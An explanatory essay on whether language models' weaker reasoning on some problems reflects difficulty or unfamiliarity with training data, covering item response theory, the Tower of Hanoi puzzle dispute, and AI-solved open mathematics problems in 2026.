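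Researchers have started to apply influence functions to the worked solutions that teach models to reason. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used these functions to choose fine-tuning examples, which improved performance in mathematics more than other selection methods did, at least within one family of models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports that hard programming problems, like hard mathematics problems, strongly influenced mathematical reasoning.

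Reinforcement learning is harder to trace. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that most tracing methods assume a fixed set of training data, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the model does. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) notes that researchers have tested these methods mostly on static, supervised training.

Experiments that change the training data give clearer evidence. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained model could nearly match versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming if its answer began with a suitable cue, such as "Okay". Reinforcement learning made that opening more likely. The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data for a later stage of training, and starting an answer with "Chicken" also set off reasoning. The model had learned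 from its data when to reason, even when the cue was an arbitrary word, but the cue contains no part of any solution.

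## Could difficulty explain the gaps instead of unfamiliarity?

The mathematics that appears least often in print tends to be long, abstract or specialized, which makes it hard for anyone. A school word problem takes a few familiar operations, and the web has many similar problems. A problem about associative rings may need definitions that take a semester to learn and a long argument in which one mistake invalidates the result. Few people write such problems because few people can solve them. A solver that had studied every branch equally would still do worse on ring theory, so its scores would correlate with the amount of published text even if that amount had no effect on them. The low scores on rings and algebras in *SOOHAK* are as consistent with this explanation as with a shortage of training data.

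Length alone can create a wide gap in scores. If a solver gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it solves 95% of five-step problems but only 13% of 200-step problems, although no single step is harder. At 99.9% per step, those scores rise to 99.5% and 82%. If difficulty explains the gaps, they should therefore shrink as models become more reliable, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that models depend less on familiar material.

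### Measures of difficulty that disagree

Testing this explanation requires a measure of difficulty. The usual measures are how long people take, how many steps a solution has, and what share of models fail. These measures often rank the same problems differently.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) collected public results for six sets of questions, including GSM8K, MATH, ARC (school science) and MMLU-Pro (multiple choice). Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each set. The researchers used the pattern of right and wrong answers to rate how hard each question was for models, then compared these ratings with simpler signs of difficulty.

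| Question set | Other sign of difficulty | Rank correlation with the model-based rating |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

On MATH, two measures that both sound like measures of length gave opposite impressions. School grade and expert ratings did little better, with only a weak positive correlation with the model-based ratings on ARC.

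*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that human contestants scored higher on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while the models it tested scored lower. Difficulty for people can't explain why models did worse on the exam that people found easier. The paper suggests that the 2024 exam had leaked into the training data. Each exam has few problems, so this is only weak evidence.

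Each measure also has its own weakness. The number of steps depends on the method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one takes 99 additions, but the formula 100 × 101 / 2 takes only one multiplication and one division. Human time depends on who is timed, since a specialist may need a minute for a lemma that takes a student a day. The share of models that fail depends on which models were tested, though item response theory corrects for that.

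### How item response theory works

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students often take different versions of an exam. It estimates the ability of every solver and the difficulty of every problem together, using the formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a particular solver answers a particular problem correctly.
- θ (theta) is the solver's ability.
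- b is the problem's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success.
- a is the problem's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger solvers from weaker ones. If a is 0, every solver has a 50% chance and the problem reveals nothing about ability.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Kordi and colleagues used the simplest version, in which every problem has the same discrimination.

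Suppose that a is 1 and two problems have difficulties of 0 and 1. The invented solvers below have abilities of 1 and 4.

| Ability | Score at difficulty 0 | Score at difficulty 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The gap nearly vanishes, although the difficulty of both problems is unchanged. The same would happen if the second problem were as long as the first but less familiar, and the unfamiliarity lowered a solver's chances by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from a shrinking gap in percentage points whether difficulty or unfamiliarity explains the gap, or even whether the underlying disadvantage has become smaller.

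Odds are more informative here than percentages. The odds of success are P/(1 − P), and on the easier problem they are about 2.7 times as high as on the harder one for both solvers. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a simple sum, to which we can add a term for familiarity:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − γd + βf

In this version, d is a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps, that doesn't come from the models' scores. Each unit of difficulty lowers performance by γ (gamma). Familiarity is f, and each unit of it raises performance by β (beta).

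The trouble starts when rare problems are always the hard ones. If f = −d for every problem, the equation becomes

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − (γ + β)d

The scores then determine only the sum of γ and β. If the sum is 1, difficulty could account for all of it, or familiarity could, and both explanations predict the same score for every solver on every problem. Testing more problems of the same kind would not distinguish them, so researchers need some problems that are common but long and others that are rare but short. The table gives invented scores for a solver with an ability of 1 when γ and β are both 1.

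| | Short (d = 0) | Long (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Common (f = 1) | 88% | 73% |
| Rare (f = 0) | 73% | 50% |

A benchmark made up of common short problems and rare long ones would show only the scores of 88% and 50%. The scores on common long problems and rare short ones show that length and rarity contribute equally to the gap.

In practice, difficulty and rarity are correlated, but not perfectly, so researchers can estimate their separate effects only imprecisely. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − r²). If r is 0.9, researchers need about five times as many problems to get the same precision as they would if the two were uncorrelated.

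### Does difficulty for models match the time people need?

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that how difficult tasks are for models can closely track how long they take people. It applied item response theory to results from several benchmarks, with a separate discrimination parameter for each task. METR, an evaluation organization, had published human completion times for 170 of the tasks, which were mostly in software and AI research.

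Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people took (R² = 0.81). People took about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty, and about 11.5 times as long for three extra units.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times for cybersecurity challenges. About 92% of the predictions fell between half and twice the recorded time, though R² was only 0.45. A simpler method, based on the share of models that succeeded, did worse. It badly underestimated the times because it did not account for how capable those models were.

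METR's strong correlation is compatible with the weak ones that Kordi and colleagues found. They compared models' results with grade levels, numbers of steps and expert ratings, not with measured times. Their question sets also cover a narrower range of difficulty than METR's tasks, which run from single computer operations to research engineering that takes hours. Age similarly predicts height well among people from 1 to 20 years old but poorly within one school class. Most mathematical benchmarks also cover a narrow range, so METR's result doesn't guarantee that human time predicts which of two competition problems is harder for a model.

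Liu and colleagues also estimate that the length of task the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months, which corresponds to a rise in ability of about 0.85 units on their scale. At that rate, if a were 1 for every task, ability would rise from 1 to 4, as in the invented example, in about 21 months. The gap could shrink from 23 points to 3 in that time.

The tasks far from the line matter most for the familiarity dispute. A task that takes people ten minutes but defeats most models may be rare in the training data, or it may require something else that models lack. Liu and colleagues suggest adding information about each task to the formula, such as whether it needs knowledge from after a model's training ended. That would be a step toward a familiarity term, but they have not estimated one.

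### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

If hard problems require more of the same ability as easy ones, practice on easy problems should help with hard ones. Kordi and colleagues tested this by sorting each question set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest for models. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

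Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some scores fell below what the model had scored before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on neighboring groups but much worse on the middle and harder groups. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on easy ones. Qwen models transferred somewhat better on GSM8K, but Llama models did not.

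These results conflict with some earlier studies, including one by Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues think this is partly because the earlier studies often relied on human ratings of difficulty. Questions that people rate as hard may include many that are easy for models, which would make transfer from easy to hard look better than it is.

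The losses also show a limit of the formula behind the ratings. The formula gives each model a single ability θ, so training that raises θ must improve the model's chances on every question, even if the gain is tiny on the easiest and hardest. Fine-tuning helped with some questions and hurt with others, so it changed something more specific than general ability.

Questions in neighboring groups may share topics or formats as well as difficulty, in which case the study partly measures familiarity. A tenth of GSM8K or MATH is also only about 130 problems, and going through them five times may have taught the models a style of answer more than any mathematics. The result is good evidence that training on a narrow set of problems gives narrow gains, but it doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

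### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles seem to offer a cleaner test because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four such puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
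| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 when n is 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

They tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and used a program to check every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, eventually to zero or nearly zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

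Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models lack general problem-solving skills for planning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interpreted the result more specifically in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calling it the latest in a long line of demonstrations that neural networks struggle beyond what they have been trained on. But a puzzle with ten disks takes four times as many moves as one with eight, so performance would also fall if difficulty were the cause.

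The comparison between puzzles is more relevant to training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. They add that nobody can say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

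Shojaee and colleagues did not count examples of either puzzle, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty here. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, notes that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a choice among many moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that an 11-move solution leaves far less to search than a 255-move one. But that difference matters only to a solver that searches, and a solver that knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search.

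Lawsen's best-known objection is about the length of the answers. In a repeat of the experiment that circulated online, a model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list of moves, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move on eight disks typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, so most of these failures were real mistakes.

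The objection about River Crossing was correct for some of the puzzles. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, yet the first version of the paper counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from the revised version but kept their conclusion, because the models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

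Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small. This shows that they could state the method, but programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online, so the models may have recalled one. The test replaces a long answer with a short and very familiar one, so it changes both difficulty and familiarity.

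Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate knowing a method from carrying it out by putting an algorithm in the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that execution was the problem in Tower of Hanoi. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in the prompt was a trial-and-error search with backtracking, so the model still had to search for the right moves.

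### What later repeats found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that token limits were not the main constraint on this puzzle.

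Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large puzzle has an easy routine in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over, one pair per trip, so no actor is ever without their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. The small puzzle has few solutions and no such routine. The number of moves therefore ranks these puzzles in the wrong order of difficulty, and a fair test of familiarity would need a better measure.

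Splitting Tower of Hanoi into single moves worked much better than splitting it into short runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk version, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. It asked for each move separately and chose among repeated answers by vote. For example, if each answer is right 99% of the time, a model has only an 8% chance of getting 255 moves right in a row. Taking the majority of three independent answers for each move cuts the error rate to about 0.03% and raises the chance of a perfect run to 93%. The models could therefore make each move, and the collapse on long puzzles came largely from small errors adding up.

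Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, came closest to testing the effect of length separately from familiarity. They asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle but labeled the disks in random order, so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. They also supplied a rule for choosing the disk, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when written in binary. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary. Its last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The models didn't have to devise a strategy, but their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

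They explain the collapse by noise in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that picks out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The noise builds up with length, and the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

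where c is the length of the task. With an r of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant amount of noise can thus produce what looks like a sudden loss of ability. The formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, on three models from 2025, but failed for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked again when they made the model follow a fixed procedure, so they suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers grew.

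A good fit doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity, because r differs between tasks and could be lower for practiced ones. All three models did worse at adding binary numbers than at adding decimal numbers with the same number of digits. Binary addition has only four single-digit sums, against 100 in decimal, so by that measure it should be easier. The difference could come from lack of practice or from the difficulty of tracking position in a long string of zeros and ones.

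Checker Jumping shows a different pattern of errors. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. Errors in Tower of Hanoi were rare and spread evenly over the moves. In large Checker Jumping puzzles, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers can't fix those moves, because most of the answers are wrong. Letting the models look several moves ahead helped, and o4-mini then solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color.

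Different models also largely had trouble with different moves. If the puzzle itself made certain moves hard, we would expect most models to have trouble with the same ones. Differences in the models' training or design could produce this pattern, and Pushkin and Abbé did not have the training data to check whether training was the cause.

Newer models' accuracy still drops sharply on some puzzles as the puzzles get larger. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50 percentage points once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that the accuracy of a model using real algorithms should decline gradually, so a sharp fall points to pattern matching. But their own formula for accumulated errors predicts a sharp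 fall in Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would succeed 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on Blocks World and that its chain of thought grew in proportion to the plan's complexity. None of these repeats includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether a collapse would still occur at these sizes today, or where it would begin.

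### Are the two accounts really rivals?

A difficulty rating estimated from models' answers already includes the effect of familiarity. Suppose two kinds of problem each take ten equally simple steps, but one is common in every model's training data and the other is rare. If models fail the rare kind more often, item response theory gives it a higher difficulty rating, b. A researcher who then compares only problems with the same b will find no gap between common and rare ones, because matching on b has removed the effect of familiarity.

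In the equation with a familiarity term, a rating that leaves out f amounts to

b = γd − βf

Two problems with the same b can therefore differ in familiarity only if they also differ in d. The less familiar one must be easier in some other way, perhaps because it has fewer steps. Using thousands of models doesn't solve this, since most of them learned from similar text.

Measuring difficulty by human time has a milder version of the same flaw. METR timed people who knew the field but not the particular task, so its times include whatever those people had to work out for the first time. People and models may lack practice at the same problems, so matching problems on human time could hide part of the effect of familiarity.

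Difficulty and unfamiliarity can also be parts of the same explanation. Lack of practice makes each step less reliable, and the errors compound over a long problem. If a solver gets 99.9% of practiced steps right and 99% of unpracticed ones, the gap in accuracy is 0.9 points on a one-step problem and about 68 points on a 200-step problem. The larger gap requires both length and unfamiliarity, so it makes little sense to attribute it to just one. The two explanations are alternatives only if difficulty means something fixed before training, such as the number of steps in a stated method.

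An experiment can separate difficulty from unfamiliarity by giving two copies of a model extra practice on different tasks. For example, copy A could practice addition in base eight, and copy B could get the same amount of practice in base nine. Both copies would then take tests in both bases. The results below are invented.

| | Base eight | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A (practiced base eight) | 88% | 62% |
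| Copy B (practiced base nine) | 73% | 82% |

In log-odds, copy A scores about 2 in base eight and 0.5 in base nine, and copy B scores about 1 and 1.5. Copy A's advantage in base eight over base nine is therefore 1.5, and copy B's is −0.5. If base nine is harder, that adds the same amount to both advantages, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference of 2 includes the benefit of practice twice, once for each copy, so β is 1. The average of the two advantages, 0.5, is how much harder base nine is when practice is equal.

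Running the test on both short and long sums would show whether practice matters more as problems get longer. If practice in one base also helped with the other, the estimate would be too low, so a third copy of the model without extra practice would be useful.

Existing experiments use parts of this design. McCoy and colleagues matched the steps in common and rare tasks but could not change GPT-4's training. Tong and colleagues controlled the training of their shortest-path models and compared long routes with their shorter parts, but did not train another copy on the long routes while holding out the short ones. Goudarzi and colleagues rotated the training problems in a similar way and gave every copy the same test. Only the developers of the strongest commercial models could run the full experiment on them, because it requires changing their training data.

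## What do the open problems solved in 2026 show about reasoning beyond the training data?

Nobody has solved an open problem before, so a model that solves one can't have copied the solution from its training data. Open problems are therefore a stronger test than rewritten benchmark problems, for which researchers could rarely rule out a leak.

Sometimes a problem stays on a list of open problems although somebody has published the answer, perhaps under another name or as a step in a longer proof. François Charton, an engineer at AxiomMath, notes in Physics World that language models have proved useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature. A model that solves a minor open problem may therefore have found a published answer, but this is unlikely for a conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades.

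A model that solves an open problem produces a solution that was not in its training data, but it may use methods that were. The data may have included partial results on the problem, failed approaches, and the theorem from another field that settles it.

### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date in 2026 | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | An internal OpenAI model | A counterexample to the unit distance conjecture |
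| August 1 | OpenAI's Astra, before its release | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| October 6 | An internal OpenAI model | 722 papers on 372 problems |
| November 20 | Anthropic's Claude models, with Levent Alpöge | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but rearranging them into two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he conjectured. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reports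 that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

For the August results, OpenAI chose problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, at the prices of an earlier model. One problem concerns triangles whose sides are all the same color. If you connect every pair of six points with a red or blue line, at least one such triangle must appear. Five points are not enough to guarantee one, and with three colors you need 17. Astra proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colors increases. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, but the system produced the mathematical arguments.

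The most celebrated October result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros had real parts between 0 and 1. The October proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

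Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a person who had proved the October result would have won an instant Fields Medal (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). The proof has a Lean version, and human experts have since explained its argument (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

The proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later is harder to credit to a model alone. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the mathematician Frank Calegari writes that Alpöge has perhaps been better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems, but he can't tell how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The October release is better evidence of what a model does with little guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math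 problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. djbinder calls the best systems superhuman at this task and considers the wave of solutions unprecedented in the history of science.

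Specialists had failed for decades to solve several of these problems, so the results are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat solutions they have seen. But famous problems tend to have a large literature, so a model attempting one has plenty of relevant material to draw on, even though it lacks the solution. Open problems that hardly anyone has written about would be a different test.

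### How often did the models fail?

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI gave the October model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234, make up 5.9% of the problems the model was given.

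The success rate also depends on which problems the model receives and how long it works on them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. For the ten August results, OpenAI didn't say how many attempts had failed. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeats a rumor that the team tried about 500 problems, which would make the rate 2%. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5%, and mentioned that Astra had failed at the Millennium Prize Problems. The apparent rise from about 2% in August to 9.3% in October doesn't show how much the models improved, because the August figure is based on a rumor and the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

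The October results cover 17 fields. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a survey of the release by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, counts 40 problems in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics, 36 in algebraic and complex geometry, and 31 in number theory. In January, Daniel Litt had called models weak in algebraic geometry and number theory.

These counts don't rank the model's abilities by field, because reports on the release don't include the number of problems it attempted in each one. The table shows how much the comparison depends on those numbers, using two invented assumptions. One column is based on OpenAI trying the same number of problems in all 17 fields, about 235 each. The other divides the 4,000 problems among fields in the same proportions as ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models ranked by importance. The fields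 may also be defined differently in the two sources.

| Field | Problems with results | Rate if all fields had equal attempts | Rate if attempts followed the ProofAtlas mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 17% | 9% |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Number theory | 31 | 13% | 3% |

The model is almost as good at number theory as at combinatorics under the first assumption, but succeeds four times as often in combinatorics under the second. Without the true number of attempts in each field, we can't say whether the model is better in some fields than in others, or whether its success follows the amount of text on each field. The true success rates would show whether there is a gap to explain, as benchmark scores by branch do for older models. But a lower rate in number theory could still mean that its unsolved problems are harder.

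*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), published on the AI and mathematics website *Proofs and Prompts*, collects short reactions from mathematicians. One of them, Xiaolei Wu, found that the October list included almost all the major open problems in group theory, though not the Whitehead conjecture. This is one specialist's first impression, but it suggests a success rate on the field's best-known problems far above 9.3%.

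A problem's fame may help the model more generally. Leech and colleagues count 90 problems from the ProofAtlas list among the October results. The list has 500 problems, so the model succeeded on at least 18% of those it tried, about twice its overall rate. Important problems are usually harder, so we might have expected a lower rate. Perhaps the larger literature around them gave the model more to work with. OpenAI may also have spent more computing power on famous problems, or been less interested in publishing minor results.

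### Tests with a fixed list of problems

In the First Proof project, a team of mathematicians gives AI systems ten research problems whose authors have solved them but not published the solutions. Failures can't be left out of the success rate because the number of problems is known, and the solutions can't be in the training data.

In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI tested a model it was still training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also thought its proof of problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The model solved two problems at first and at least three more as its training continued.

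OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The score of five is therefore partly due to human guidance.

The second round, in June, had stricter rules and was open only to publicly available models. OpenAI and three academic groups took part, and paid experts graded the proofs. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, and some cases were borderline. The best system, IMProofBench, solved six or seven. It was built around the same ChatGPT model but could consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when that model got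 stuck. The consultation is a plausible reason for the higher score, but a difference of two problems is too small to prove it.

According to Howlett, the systems were particularly good at finding obscure references and persistently trying familiar techniques. In one case, an AI used a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. Even when the solution is new to the model, success on an unpublished problem may therefore depend more on persistence than on an unfamiliar idea.

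Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is another fixed list, made up of unsolved problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Such a matrix is extremely hard to find, though a computer can check one in moments. In August, Understanding AI reported that AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. Neither this count nor First Proof includes the models behind the October and November results, so both probably understate what the best models can do now.

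### Are models especially good at counterexamples?

If AI had solved open problems mainly by finding counterexamples, it might have succeeded by guessing and checking, without much reasoning. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that a proof must cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object, so someone looking for one can keep guessing.

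The Jacobian conjecture fits this description well. It concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks areas near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. In July 2026, AI found a counterexample only a few lines long. Schneier suggests in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that the AI found it by combining a learned intuition with an extensive computer search.

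In August, a few days after Astra's ten results, the Fields medalist Gowers (2026) discussed whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. He noted that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples, including the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, but that models could also prove difficult statements. Anyone who thinks that counterexamples are their specialty needs to define "counterexample" and explain why models would suit that kind of problem.

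Defining a counterexample is harder than it sounds. Gowers gives the example of Ivan Vinogradov, who proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The theorem refutes the claim that for every number N, some larger odd number is not the sum of three primes. By a purely logical definition, an N for which that claim fails is a counterexample, so Vinogradov found one. No mathematician would describe the theorem that way, because the work was in proving that all the larger odd numbers are sums of three primes.

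The unit distance result is similar in some ways. Erdős's conjecture was about how fast a number grows, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that all of them have enough pairs of points at unit distance. Gowers also counts the result on colored triangles among the counterexamples, and it too needs an argument that covers arbitrarily many colors. Guessing and checking explains these two results much less well than it explains the Jacobian one.

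Later figures don't support the idea that the models are especially good at finding counterexamples, which were a small minority of the 372 October results. Leech and colleagues count 78, or 21%. 机器之心 found about 50 in a rough search of the summaries for words such as "counterexample", so the total depends on the definition. It also found that the results were mostly disproofs in algebra and operator algebras, but mostly proofs in other fields.

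The pattern that Gowers described was real, but it rested on a few famous cases. The models may also have become better at proofs between August and October. Gowers expected his assessment to become outdated quickly, and one part of it did. He had argued that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would have led to many more results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI published its 722 papers. There were also more than 3,600 failures, so the papers don't show that the model was better than people at every aspect of mathematics.

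### Old methods in new places

Some mathematicians credit the results mainly to how much mathematics the models were trained on. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works on combinatorics and theoretical computer science at Oxford, argues in *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) that a key ingredient is training on the entire past literature of mathematics, which no person could read in full. She expects AI to solve many existing problems but doubts that it will ever supply the key ideas needed for further progress. Schneier similarly divides the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques that the experts on a problem either did not know or did not think of using.

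The Erdős problems fit this reading. Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of them easy to state, and few have had as much attention as the unit distance problem. According to Scientific American, the problems became a showcase for language models as mathematical search engines. If a little-studied question needs only a lemma from an old paper, a system that can draw on that paper has a large advantage over a mathematician who doesn't know it.

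Even the quasi-Riemann proof draws heavily on earlier work. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain ones are excluded. But the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who described its originality as "nothing much". Yet although every specialist had access to the earlier work, nobody, according to Calegari, had imagined a proof of this result that did not also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

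Applying a method to a distant field can also be read as the kind of transfer that models supposedly lack. The unit distance proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had settled other important problems.

In his reaction to the October release, also in the Proofs and Prompts collection, Roman Sauer describes how OpenAI's model used his favorite technique to solve two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of a sphere) with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The model's solutions also used a paper on curvature in which Sauer and Sabine Braun had applied the technique, and a paper by Hannah Alpert that extended their work.

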